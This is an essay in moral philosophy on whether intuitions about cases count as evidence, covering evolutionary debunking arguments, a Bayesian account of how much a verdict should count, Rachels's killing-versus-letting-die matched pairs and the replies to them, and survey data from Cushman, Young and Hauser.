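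Kahane and other colleagues reported in 2015 that people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several do not generally show more impartial concern for everyone's good. Approval was associated with more egoistic attitudes and some psychopathic traits, and it didn't predict whether people held typically utilitarian views about helping distant strangers. Someone may approve of pushing the stranger off the bridge because he cares equally about all six people, or because the act doesn't bother him much. Singer can still say that approving is correct, but he can't assume that people who approve have reasoned their way to Sidgwick's axiom.

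### Do the brain scans support the conclusion?

Berker argues that the neuroscience contributes nothing to Singer's case even if Greene's theory is right. If Singer said only that emotion produces the verdict against pushing, he would still have to explain why emotion is a bad guide to morality, and many philosophers think it is a good one. Calling the emotion an unreliable shortcut doesn't help. Psychologists know the right answers about probability, so they can show that mental shortcuts give wrong ones, but people disagree about the right answers in ethics.

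A better argument relies on step 3, that the verdict responds to something morally irrelevant. But then it doesn't matter that the verdict is emotional, because we would have just as much reason to distrust it if people reached it by calm calculation from the same feature. Brain scans also can't show that a feature is morally irrelevant. We have to judge that ourselves, and our judgment is another moral intuition. The original disagreement therefore remains, since an opponent can reply with a different intuition, for instance that consequentialist judgments ignore the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person doesn't cancel a loss to another.

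Berker allows that neuroscience can provide hints, like a mathematician friend who suggests trying a particular theorem. If you find a proof that way, it doesn't depend on your friend's word. This comparison may understate the value of psychology in general. We can't judge whether a feature matters until we know which feature people are responding to, and experiments often reveal that better than introspection does. But those experiments don't need a brain scanner, and step 3 still has to be argued separately.

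Berker's objection is more damaging when applied to promises than to trolley cases. Nearly everyone agrees that killing someone with your bare hands is no worse in itself than killing from a distance, though Kamm and others would deny that this is the real difference between the trolley cases. To dismiss Ross's verdict in the same way, Singer would need the premise that breaking a promise makes no moral difference apart from its effects, which is exactly what Ross denies.

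### Debunking the utilitarian's own principles

Evolution also shaped the minds utilitarians use to think about principles. As Berker points out, it shaped our ability to do mathematics as well, so an evolutionary origin can't by itself discredit a judgment. Richard Joyce accepts a more careful evolutionary argument and concludes that all our moral judgments are unjustified. Sharon Street thinks this would follow only if values existed independently of our attitudes. Neither conclusion would help a utilitarian who wants to keep some moral judgments and discard others.

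Singer answers that Sidgwick's axiom doesn't look like something evolution would favor. This may be true of impartiality, but utilitarians also need the claim that pain is bad, and few judgments can have been more useful to our ancestors. Howard Nye makes this point in a chapter of Daly's *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods* (2015). Our judgment that there is a strong reason not to hit ourselves with hammers for no purpose may well be an adaptation, but nobody should trust it less for that reason. If Singer accepts that pain is bad even though this judgment was useful, he can't reject the duty to keep promises merely because reciprocity was useful too.

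Singer has also suggested, with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, that a judgment is more trustworthy if it was only a by-product of evolution and never an advantage. Nye replies that this makes no difference, because the simplest explanation of why we have the by-product doesn't involve moral truth either.

Explanations from culture and emotion also apply to principles that utilitarians favor. Singer says that Christianity has shaped our intuitions about abortion and euthanasia, but Nye observes that it probably shaped modern beliefs in human equality too. Emotion raises a similar problem for Singer's most famous example. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save a pair of $200 shoes, but not wrong to keep $200 that could save even more lives through an aid organization. Emotion probably explains why saving the child in the pond seems so urgent. If we discarded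 the verdicts most influenced by emotion, we would give up the duty to save the child and still think we may ignore the aid organization, which is the opposite of what Singer wants.

### Intuitions less open to bias

An argument about origins could still work if it included an account of which biases to look for and which judgments they are likely to affect. Huemer (2008) tries to provide one in *Revisionary Intuitionism*. Unlike Singer, he thinks all moral knowledge ultimately comes from intuition, but he doesn't think all intuitions deserve equal trust. He argues that we should look for a large set of intuitions that fit together, and be suspicious of those that people in other cultures don't share, that flatter our own society, that benefit us personally, or that favor behavior which would have helped our ancestors reproduce.

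Evidence that a judgment is biased doesn't show that the opposite judgment is true. If I learn that my upbringing explains my disapproval of polygamy, I have a reason not to rely on that disapproval, but no evidence yet that polygamy is permissible.

Huemer thinks judgments about particular cases are especially open to bias, because they arouse stronger emotions than abstract principles do and because evolution and culture mostly favor specific kinds of behavior. Our ancestors did little abstract reasoning, and our culture may have no view about, say, the most general criterion for having a right. He is even more suspicious of principles of middling generality, such as "Adultery is wrong", because they are concrete enough to arouse our prejudices and general enough to have exceptions we haven't thought of. Ross's duties of fidelity and gratitude are at this middle level, though the words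 "prima facie" allow for many of the exceptions.

Abstract principles also have a weakness, because we tend to accept a generalization after thinking only of typical examples. "If X caused Y, then Y would not have happened without X" sounds right, but most people drop it as soon as they hear about two assassins who fire at the same man. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but Righty's would have killed him a moment later. Lefty caused the death, even though the man would have died anyway.

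Huemer puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how our evaluations can fit together without implying that any particular thing is good or bad. One is that if a first outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third. Another is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. When a surprising example seems to conflict with one of these principles, we call it a paradox and keep the principle.

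He shows how such a principle could count against common-sense morality. Most people think that a driver rushing two dying passengers to the hospital may not run over a child who is in the way. More generally, they think that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they bring others a slightly greater benefit. Now suppose that two acts both harm someone in one of these ways, with the following effects on two people's well-being:

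| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | −1 | +2 |
| Act B | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

Each act seems wrong, so the formal principle implies that doing both is wrong. But doing both leaves everybody better off. A defender of common sense could reject the formal principle, insist that doing both is wrong, or say that act B is no longer the forbidden kind of harm if act A will also happen. Huemer doesn't claim to have ruled these answers out, only that consequentialism would gain if they failed. The third seems fairly natural, since someone who loses one unit and gains two in the same transaction has little to complain about. A version with broken promises would trouble Ross even less. He already held that we may not break a promise to someone in order to give that person one extra unit of good, so he can say that breaking both promises is wrong too.

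Ross attacked the principle that acts with equally good outcomes have the same moral status. This principle is abstract but not formal in Huemer's sense. It makes a substantial claim about what matters, so it could be an overgeneralization. Huemer's contrast suggests a test. If the principle loses its appeal once we think about promises, as the claim about causes does once we consider Lefty and Righty, we probably accepted it without considering enough cases. If it still seems true and the promise seems like a paradox, it deserves more trust. But people respond differently. Ross found that the principle lost its appeal, while Smart thought it monstrous to follow a rule at the cost of a worse result.

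### Principles that stay plausible once clarified

Nye gives cases an even smaller role. He thinks a case can suggest a principle or clarify what it means, but a conflict between a principle and our reaction to a case is never in itself a reason to reject the principle. In his view, we should accept the set of basic principles that seems most plausible once we understand what they mean.

He worries that fitting principles to cases protects our prejudices. He imagines an English aristocrat who often beats his peasants and finds it somewhat plausible that there is less reason not to beat a man who isn't a gentleman. The aristocrat then reflects that being a gentleman is mostly a matter of parentage, schooling and manners, and finds it much more plausible that these have no bearing on whether to cause someone pain. But the cruder principle fits far more of his intuitions. If he may trade plausibility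 for fit, he can keep that principle and claim that Rawls's method justifies the beatings.

Cases are still useful for clarifying principles. Suppose someone proposes the fair-sounding principle that we never have to make extra sacrifices because others fail to do their share. Imagine two drowning children and two bystanders, each of whom could save one child at the cost of a pair of shoes. The other bystander walks away, and saving the second child as well would ruin your jacket. The principle implies that you may let that child drown. In Nye's view, the case counts against the principle because it shows how petty the idea was all along, not because the principle fails to match our verdict.

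These two uses of a case are hard to separate. The drowning child makes the fairness principle look petty only because we judge that leaving the child would be wrong. An opponent of utilitarianism could equally say that the voyeur shows what it means to care only about outcomes. Nye would probably answer that this depends on whether the principle still seems plausible in itself after we have thought about the voyeur. People will disagree about that, as they do about the voyeur himself.

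Nye's method also doesn't inherently favor utilitarianism. He counts both Ross and Sidgwick among those who used it, and the principle "A promise gives us some reason to keep it" seems quite plausible on its own. Ross's argument could therefore survive in its safer form, which relies on this principle and treats the case of 1,000 units against 1,001 as an illustration.

### Equal standing at the start

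The usual alternative is reflective equilibrium, in which principles and verdicts correct each other. Galan Tames's master's thesis, *Intuitions about Cases and Principles* (2018), which Nye supervised, defends a version that gives them equal weight at first. It argues that we should give some credence to a judgment if it seems plausible to us, that a judgment about a case can seem just as plausible as a principle, and that when we begin an inquiry, we have no reason to think that judgments about cases are systematically unreliable. The second claim is hard to deny, since most people feel at least as sure that they may lie to a Nazi official to save refugees as they do of any general principle about lying.

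Singer and Huemer would object to the third part, but it concerns only the beginning of an inquiry. Someone can start with equal trust in both kinds of judgment, learn about the biases that affect verdicts on cases, and end up trusting principles more. Daniels's wide version of reflective equilibrium allows this. Singer says he doesn't object to a version wide enough to let us reject all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he complains that it is then "close to vacuous". That seems too harsh, because a method that lets us reject any belief can still require a reason for doing so, just as a jury needs a reason to reject a witness's testimony. Sandberg and Juth (2011) also defend reflective equilibrium against Singer, partly by examining the method he uses in *Practical Ethics*.

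### Do ethicists use intuitions as evidence at all?

Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, thinks this debate misdescribes what moral philosophers do. He agrees that they start from claims that happen to be intuitive, but denies that they offer a claim's intuitiveness as a reason to believe it. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says it would be wrong to return weapons to a friend who has gone mad. The dialogue then gives the reason that friends owe each other good and not harm. If that reason is sound, it doesn't matter whether the verdict was intuitive.

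Thomson's work on trolleys is a better example because the intuitions conflict. In one of her cases, a mayor has invited a convalescent to picnic on a disused side track and promised him that no trolley will ever come that way. A trolley is now heading towards five people, and only the mayor can divert it, which would send it into the picnicker. Thomson's friends surprised her by saying that he may do it. She responded by looking for reasons on each side. Herok argues that if she had been treating intuitions as data, she might instead have counted how many people shared each intuition or asked whose was stronger.

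Herok is persuasive about these texts, but Ross is a difficult case for Herok's "never", because he called the convictions of thoughtful people the data of ethics. The reasons Herok finds also have to stop somewhere. If someone asks why friends owe each other good, a philosopher may have little to say except that it seems true.

Part of the dispute is about the word "evidence". Nevin Climenhaga says we use something as evidence for a claim if it makes us more confident in the claim. Herok objects that published arguments may have little to do with their authors' beliefs. William Lycan, for example, has written that he wouldn't bet even $10 on doctrines he would "kill and die for" in print. But a reader who wants to know what to believe can still ask how much a verdict should change her confidence in a theory.

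### How much one verdict should count

Suppose a woman is 50% confident that acts with equally good outcomes always have the same moral status. She thinks carefully about a case in which keeping and breaking a secret promise would do equal good, and breaking it still seems worse to her. How far her confidence should fall depends on how much more likely she was to have this reaction if the principle is false than if it is true.

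Suppose she starts out 50% confident in the principle and has a 90% chance of reacting this way if it is false. If her intuitions are so reliable that the chance is only 10% when the principle is true, her confidence should fall to (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%. But if Singer is right about reciprocity, and an inherited dislike of cheats would give her the same reaction 60% of the time even if the principle were true, her confidence should fall only to 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 40%. A utilitarian who started at 90% would fall to about 86%. If the reaction were equally likely either way, neither should change their confidence. A debunking argument therefore only has to show that we would probably have reached the verdict even if the principle were true, not that the verdict is false.

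Next she considers more promises, to dying friends, absent friends and forgetful friends, and breaking each one seems wrong. If these reactions were independent, each would multiply the odds on the principle by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds, and her confidence in it would fall quickly. But they may all come from the same dislike of cheats. Suppose that, if the principle is true, there is a 50% chance that her dislike is strong enough to make every broken promise seem wrong. If it isn't that strong, each broken promise has a 20% chance of seeming wrong. The chance that any single one seems wrong is still 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%. If the principle is false, suppose there is a 90% chance that they all seem wrong to her.

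| Promises that seem wrong to break | Confidence in the principle if the reactions are independent | Confidence if they may share a source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 37% |
| 5 | 12% | 36% |
| 10 | 2% | 36% |

In the last column, her confidence never falls below about 36%, however many promises she considers. Once she has allowed for a general dislike of cheating, she learns almost nothing from a tenth example of cheating. She would learn more from a verdict that this dislike can't explain, perhaps one about the voyeur, who has made no promise to anyone.

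Huemer gives an example in which agreement is strong evidence. A detective questions six witnesses separately about a getaway car. Four give four different license numbers, but the other two both say X78 41A. Most of the witnesses are wrong, yet that number is almost certainly right, because the chance of any two of them giving the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million. If the two had talked to each other first, their agreement would be very weak evidence.

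Moral intuitions, like the testimony of witnesses who have talked to each other, are not independent evidence. In the survey about Alice's promise to Becky, about 59 of the 77 respondents shared Ross's intuition, but they may have had similar upbringings and certainly had the same evolutionary history, so they count as far fewer than 59 independent witnesses. The philosophers who find Sidgwick's axiom self-evident are not independent either, since many of them first read it in the same few books.

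## Whether a matched pair can isolate what matters morally

Ross and Singer disagree about how much weight our moral judgments about cases deserve, but both argue from pairs of cases, Ross about promises and Singer about trolleys. Both assume that if two cases differ in only one feature, we can tell whether that feature matters morally by asking whether the cases differ morally. Much of the debate about this assumption concerns one pair of cases, in which two men each want a child dead.

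### Two cousins in the bath

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels criticized a policy that the American Medical Association had endorsed in 1973. It let doctors stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent, but forbade mercy killing. Rachels points out that a patient dying of throat cancer may suffer longer if the doctor withholds treatment than if the doctor gives a lethal injection, so killing can have the better outcome. He thinks many people object anyway because they believe killing is worse in itself than letting someone die. To test that belief, he needs two cases with the same outcome.

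Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He sneaks into the bathroom while the boy is in the bath, drowns him, and makes it look like an accident. Jones will also inherit a fortune if his young cousin dies, and he sneaks into the bathroom planning to drown him. As he enters, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is delighted. He stands ready to push the boy's head back under, but he doesn't have to, and he watches the boy drown.

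Rachels insists that the cases be exactly alike except that one man kills and the other lets die, because otherwise something else might explain our reactions. Smith and Jones have the same motive and aim. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones's plea that he only stood there and didn't kill anyone should carry at least some weight. Rachels thinks it carries none. He concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference, so a doctor who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who lets a patient die for those reasons.

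Rachels uses Ross's method to challenge common sense. Ross expects us to see a moral difference between acts with equal outcomes, while Rachels expects us to see none where common sense implies one. In *Killing and letting die* (2001), Rachels calls the claim that killing and letting die are equally bad the Equivalence Thesis. Its consequences extend far beyond medicine. For example, it challenges the way people who give nothing to famine relief see themselves, since they may feel a little guilty but don't think of themselves as murderers.

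Rachels also tries to explain why the ordinary view is so common. Newspapers report murders every day, and murderers usually have terrible motives. We seldom hear about anyone letting a person die, except for doctors who do it out of kindness. He thinks we therefore learn to see killing as much worse than letting die, even though the difference between these cases is in the motives.

Most people who read about Smith and Jones struggle to see a moral difference between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Kamm found one by supposing that killing the culprit would bring the child back to life. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose, but not Jones. Anyone who agrees must think that the cases differ in some way, even if the two men seem equally wicked. But the test requires judging a world where one death can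 undo another, and many readers won't have a clear opinion about that.

### What if moral features don't add up?

Even if Rachels is right that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in the bathroom case of Smith and Jones, it might still make one in the hospital. Perrett (1996), in *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument*, defends the inference from the first case to the second. Perrett argues that if the distinction makes no moral difference between two otherwise similar cases, it can't be important in itself.

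Shelly Kagan objected in *The additive fallacy* (1988) that this step depends on what he called the Additive Assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate positive and negative effects of its features. If features add, killing contributes the same amount in every case, and one good pair is enough to measure it. But features might instead multiply, or combine in some other way.

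We can illustrate why this matters with an invented model in which an avoidable death has a badness of 100. We compare killing a bystander with letting a bystander die, and killing an attacker with letting an attacker die. In the first attacker case, you shoot him in self-defense. In the second, he slips off a ledge as he lunges at you, and you leave him hanging there because he is certain to attack again if you pull him up.

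If the features' effects add up, killing might add 100 to an act's badness and self-defense might subtract 200. If the effects multiply, killing might double the badness and self-defense might multiply it by zero.

| How features combine | Victim | Killing | Letting die | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Bystander | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Adding | Attacker | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Multiplying | Bystander | 200 | 100 | 100 |
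| Multiplying | Attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With addition, the difference is 100 for both victims, so either pair would reveal it. The model also implies that letting the attacker fall is better than neutral, which is a little odd. With multiplication, someone who looked only at the attacker would wrongly conclude that killing is never worse than letting die.

Multiplication doesn't explain the bathtub case, because neither Smith nor Jones has an excuse that reduces the badness to zero. But one bad feature might make another redundant. Suppose that only the worst feature of an act counts, and that killing and plotting a child's death for money each score 100 for badness. Smith's act has both features and Jones's has only the plot, so each scores 100. If someone without a wicked motive faces the same choice, killing scores 100 and letting die scores 0. On this rule, Rachels is right that Smith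 and Jones act equally badly, but his conclusion about humane doctors doesn't follow from that.

Kagan also argued that a rival pair could support the opposite conclusion. *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* contains a pair that could do this. Maria must reach a hospital soon or she will die. In one version, she comes across Wilfred, who is badly hurt and will die unless she stops, but she will die if she does. In the other, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can reach the hospital only by driving over him. In both versions, one of them will live and the other will die. It seems permissible for her to drive past the injured Wilfred, but not to run over the healthy Wilfred.

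If killing contributes the same amount in every case, the bathtub cases imply that the amount is zero and the bridge cases imply that it is more than zero. These conclusions can't both be right. We could reject one of the verdicts, or find a further difference within one of the pairs. (For example, Wilfred is already injured in only one of his cases.) Or we could accept both verdicts and give up the assumption that the contributions of features add up.

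### A difference in what we can justify

Warren Quinn offered a reason why the difference between killing and letting die might matter on the bridge but not in the bathroom. According to the encyclopedia, he held that the right not to be harmed is harder to override than the right to be helped, so killing requires a stronger justification than letting die. If there is no good reason for either, they may be equally bad.

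Suppose letting someone die requires a reason with a strength of at least 10, and killing requires one with a strength of at least 1,000.

| The agent's reason | Strength | Letting die | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To inherit money | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| To save the agent's own life | 100 | permissible | wrong |
| To save a city | 5,000 | permissible | permissible |

Only the middle row shows a difference in permissibility. Rachels's cases are in the top row, where both acts are wrong, and Maria is in the middle row. But Smith's reason falls short by 1,000 and Jones's by only 10, so Smith would be much more to blame than Jones if blame depended on the size of the shortfall. Quinn says blame depends far more on motive and expected harm, which are the same for both men. As a comparison, he says the police can enter your home without permission for reasons that wouldn't justify an ordinary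 citizen, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse.

Unequal outcomes can also hide a moral difference. Derek Parfit argued from the trolley case that we have no reason to leave a threat heading toward one group of people rather than another, since a bystander may turn the trolley from five people toward one. Kamm replied by putting five people on each track. The same number die either way, and it seems clear that the bystander must not turn the trolley. With one person on the side track, the four extra lives saved may have outweighed the objection to killing. This is a good reason to test a feature with equal outcomes, where even a small moral difference may show.

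### Can we keep addition by describing the features differently?

Some apparent exceptions to additivity disappear if we count different features. Kant thought it good when a virtuous person is happy and bad when a vicious person is, so happiness seems to add value in one case and remove it in the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that what matters is whether people get what they deserve. If getting it is worth 10 and not getting it is worth −10, a happy saint and an unhappy villain are each worth 10, an unhappy saint and a happy villain are each worth −10, and desert contributes the same amount every time. Schwarz regards additivity as a rule for describing our values in an orderly way, not as a discovery about them.

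We could do something similar for the bathtub by replacing "killing" with a narrower feature, "killing someone without already having a wicked plan", which could always add 100. But Smith has a wicked plan, so neither he nor Jones has this feature, and we can't learn how much it adds by comparing them. Kagan's problem therefore returns in another form, because although we can usually describe the features so that their effects add up, we need to know the right description before we can tell what a pair tests.

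### Features that depend on their surroundings

Kamm's Principle of Contextual Interaction holds that a property can have different effects in different contexts. Jonathan Dancy defends a related view about reasons, called holism, on which a fact that counts in favor of something in one situation may count for nothing in another, or count against it. His standard example is nonmoral. If something looks red, I usually have a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue.

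Promises may work in the same way. A promise normally gives me a reason to do what I promised, but perhaps not if you extracted it at gunpoint. Dancy would say that the absence of coercion is a condition that lets the promise be a reason, not a further reason to keep it. Ross thought that a promise, at least a valid one, always counts in favor of keeping it. If holism is right, no matched pair could establish this, and Ross's equal-good case could show only that a promise counts in that case.

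It can also be hard to tell whether a feature matters at all. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses a puzzle of Parfit's in which everyone has an excellent life, and then some people are added whose lives are worth living but less good, without affecting anyone else. Parfit called the resulting inequality a bad feature, but denied that it makes the new outcome worse than the old one. Dancy looks for two coherent ways to interpret this. If one of them works, finding that the larger population is no worse would not show that its inequality doesn't matter.

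Kamm relies heavily on cases in her own arguments, and she doesn't conclude that we can learn nothing about one pair from our verdict on another. That would follow if any feature could interact with any other in any way. Interactions also complicate medical research. A drug may help most patients but do nothing for those who take a second drug, so researchers test it with and without the second drug. Moral philosophers can likewise compare killing with letting die when the agent is greedy, and again when he isn't.

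The number of cases to compare grows quickly. Suppose that five other features might affect how much killing matters, such as the agent's motive and whether the victim consents, and that each can be present or absent. There are then 2⁵ = 32 backgrounds against which to compare killing with letting die, and the bathtub case is one of them. If the features' effects simply add, any of the 32 pairs can represent the rest, but otherwise someone has to show that the other 31 are relevantly similar.

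### Repairing the bathtub pair

Other critics accept the method but argue that Rachels used it badly. Nesbitt (1995), in *Is Killing No Worse than Letting Die?*, argued that pairs like Rachels's usually contain a feature that makes them unfit for the purpose, and that when we remove it, they support the view that killing is worse than letting die. Davson-Galle (1998), in *Killing and Relevantly Similarly Letting Die*, disputed this.

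In 2018 Scott Hill pointed out a difference between Smith and Jones that most readers had missed. Jones can save his cousin, let him die or kill him. Smith can't let his cousin die, because the boy isn't in danger until Smith attacks him. So the two men have different options, and a difference like that can spoil any comparison between agents, as with the two lifeguards.

Hill repairs the comparison by adding a third man, whom we can call Robinson. Like Jones, he sneaks in to drown his cousin and finds the boy already drowning. But Robinson insists on killing the boy himself rather than letting the accident do it. He has the same options as Jones, and the boy dies in both cases. Hill thinks that Robinson's act is worse than Jones's, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

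Zak Kopeikin replied that Robinson differs from Jones in other ways. Robinson wants to be the killer, and we may be condemning this preference instead of the act. His act may also be more violent. Kopeikin therefore designed a pair in which both men have the same options and preferences. Each finds his cousin unconscious and drowning, and doesn't care whether the boy dies by his hand or by accident. Each tosses a coin. One gets heads and gently holds the boy under until he dies. The other gets tails and watches him drown, ready to hold him under if necessary. Kopeikin sees no moral difference between the two acts, and Hill admits that he doesn't either.

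### Which verdict is the mistake?

Hill (in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*) thinks that one of the two reactions must be mistaken, and that we should ask which side can better explain the other's mistake. He contrasts a "defeating" explanation, which gives us an independent reason to distrust an intuition, with a "mere just so story", which only describes a way the intuition *could* be false. For example, I could be dreaming that I have a hand in front of me, but that possibility gives me hardly any reason to doubt that I have one.

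Hill argues that the coin cases mislead us because a coin toss makes luck as prominent as it can be. He draws on Thomas Nagel's comparison of two drunk drivers who mount the same curb in the same way, one of whom kills a family while the other hits nobody. At first the driver who killed the family seems to have done something worse, but once we concentrate on the fact that only luck separates the drivers, their acts start to look the same. Hill concludes that the more prominent luck is, the more alike two acts seem, whether or not they are.

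Hill adds that utilitarians have to accept this, since they agree that one driver's act had worse consequences. But only utilitarians who judge acts by their actual results have to accept it. If a driver's act is as bad as its expected results, the two drivers acted equally badly, and thinking about luck *corrects* our first impression. Hill's explanation therefore has much less force against a theory of expected outcomes.

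Kopeikin objects instead that the coin toss introduces moral luck only if killing is worse than letting die, because otherwise the man who gets heads has nothing to be unlucky about. Hill agrees, but replies that this makes the test useless, because the acts will seem equal whether or not killing is worse. If it is worse, luck will have hidden the difference.

The test is useless only if luck hides the difference completely. Suppose the acts would seem equal to 95% of readers if they were equal, and to 60% if killing were worse. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the acts are equal, and then finds that they seem equal, should become 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61% confident. Hill says that for many philosophers, luck substantially mutes the difference between two acts and even eliminates it. If luck sometimes only mutes the difference, the coin cases are still weak evidence that the acts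 are equal.

On the other side, Kopeikin develops Rachels's suggestion that we think badly of killing because we hear about so many horrible murders. Hill considers this a just-so story, since journalists may report murders so often because people already think killing is far worse. Hill's objection is fair, though evidence about how people acquire the attitude could strengthen Kopeikin's explanation.

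Hill also asks why Robinson's preference for killing should be bad if killing is no worse than letting die. Nobody is worse for wanting to kill in a green T-shirt instead of a red one. Hill thinks that preferring to kill is worse because killing is worse, and he can't see how else his opponents could explain it. But they can reply that a man who wants to kill is more dangerous than one who is content with accidents, because he can find a victim anywhere and the other rarely will. Utilitarians can therefore criticize Robinson's preference, as they criticized the voyeur's disposition, without saying that it made his act worse.

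Hill replies more generally that the worry about character applies to both sides. If a difference in character can make two equal acts seem different, then identical characters can make two different acts seem equal. Smith and Jones have identical characters, and so do the men with the coins.

Violence is easier to remove. In one of Hill's cases, Jones plans to murder his cousin with a gentle gas, finds that an unrelated leak will kill the cousin anyway, and lets it happen. In the matching case, Jones repairs the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill still thinks the killing is at least a bit worse. A case of Graham Oddie's avoids both the violence problem and the wicked relatives. A runaway trolley with one passenger is about to hit an empty one, and the crash will kill the passenger. You can leave it alone, or you can send it down a siding into a brick wall, which will also kill him.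 There is one agent, one victim and the same kind of death, so the case has the design that Ross's argument needed. Oddie believes that killing is no worse than letting die, and he admits that this case is a problem for his view. But sending the trolley into the wall is pointless, and our reaction may just be puzzlement that anyone would do it.

Hill's last pair is closer to ordinary life. In the first case, you press buttons over four years to spend $3,400 on things like video games, dental work and books for your children, when you could have pressed other buttons and saved a child's life. In the second, you get the same goods for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill thinks only the first is permissible. Singer would reject that verdict because of his drowning child argument. The pair also isn't perfectly matched, since you spend your own money in the first case but accept payment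 for a death in the second.

Perhaps no pair is perfectly matched. Hill considers defining a "bare-difference" pair as one in which any other differences are *due to* the difference between killing and letting die. He would then count Robinson's worse preference as one of these, since he thinks it is worse only because killing is worse. But the pair was supposed to test whether killing is worse, so we would have to answer that question before we could tell whether the pair is a good one. Hill adds that if nobody can build such pairs, Rachels's argument fails and the defenders of common sense win. However, they would also lose the argument from Robinson.

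The exchange depends on the assumption that killing matters in both pairs or in neither. If morally relevant features interact, Robinson's act could be worse than Jones's even though the coin tossers' acts are equally bad. Perhaps killing matters when the agent chooses it over letting die but not when he leaves the choice to a coin. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, though this explanation sounds contrived, and Hill and Kopeikin are right to look for mistakes before accepting it.

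### From one pair to a general claim

How much a matched pair proves depends on how general the claim being tested is. A consequentialist who judges acts only by the well-being they produce says that killing *never* matters apart from its effects. One well-matched pair in which it does matter would refute this, just as Ross needs only one promise that matters apart from its effects for his argument against Moore. Similarly, if Smith is no worse than Jones, it is false that killing is *always* worse than an otherwise similar case of letting die.

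Judith Jarvis Thomson thought nobody should have made that second claim. According to the course handout *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), she compared Alfred, who poisons his wife's coffee with cleaning fluid, with Bert, who sees his wife put it in her own coffee by mistake and withholds the antidote. Bert seems no better than Alfred. In another case, a surgeon named Charles may let his patient die for lack of a heart but may not kill a healthy person to get one, even though one person dies either way. Thomson took Charles's case to support the idea, properly understood, that killing is worse than letting die, and she thought the case of Alfred and Bert did not refute it.

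A single matched pair can show only that a feature sometimes matters, or sometimes doesn't. To learn more, we need to examine other settings. Kamm made a similar point in a 2013 Tanner Lecture at Berkeley, where she said the trolley problem concerns every case with the same structure, not just the original two. She asks, for instance, whether we may divert a trolley off its track and down a slope toward someone who is nowhere near any track. If the same verdict holds when the tracks, the victims and the motives all change, it is harder to attribute it to a peculiarity of one story.

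We also need an account of *why* the feature matters, because that can help us predict where to expect an exception. Quinn argues that people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped. Samuel Scheffler gives another account, which doesn't rely on matched pairs. He argues that to hold ourselves to moral requirements, we have to take special responsibility for what we do, as opposed to what we merely allow.

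Rachels gives an account of this kind near the end of his article, and it supports his conclusion about euthanasia better than the bathtub case does. We normally avoid causing someone's death because death is a great evil. But once a doctor and patient have rightly decided that death is no worse for this patient than going on living, that reason no longer applies. In the multiplying model, the badness of the death is then zero, and doubling zero makes no difference. This argument doesn't require killing and letting die to be equivalent in general, so someone who thinks Smith is much worse than Jones could accept it. Someone who shares Quinn's view could accept it too if the patient had asked to die, but would still object to killing a patient who had not.

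## What ordinary people judge when outcomes are equal

Hill and Kopeikin argued about the drowned cousins mostly by reporting how each case seemed to them. Psychologists have put similar cases to hundreds of people at a time to see whether people outside philosophy draw the same distinctions. Some also checked whether readers believe a story's claim that nobody is worse off, which philosophers rarely ask about.

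### Eighteen matched pairs

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) used six matched pairs of cases to test each of three distinctions: harm by action or by omission, harm as a means or as a side effect, and harm with or without physical contact.

Four of their stories involve a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless something slows or diverts it. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off the footbridge into its path. Jeff could pull a lever to keep a man from falling into its path, but doesn't. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man onto that track. In every version one man dies and five people live. Comparing Evan with Frank tests whether physical contact affects people's judgments. Comparing him with Jeff tests whether it matters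 that he acts, and comparing him with Dennis tests whether it matters that he intends the harm.

The 332 participants, volunteers on a research website, rated what each person did on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). The average ratings differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The effect sizes below are the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that difference. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

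| Distinction | Significant pairs | Average difference in rating | Effect size | Adequate explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action or omission | 6 of 6 | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.13 to 0.84 | 81% |
| Means or side effect | 6 of 6 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.15 to 0.70 | 32% |
| Contact or no contact | 5 of 6 | 0.10 to 1.07 | 0.07 to 0.62 | 60% |

Ordinary people draw these distinctions on average, though some of the differences are slight. In the action pair with the smallest difference, the action scored only 0.26 points lower than the omission, and individual answers varied so widely that some people must have rated the omission as worse. A lower rating also doesn't necessarily mean that people think an act is wrong, since they may see it as permissible rather than obligatory.

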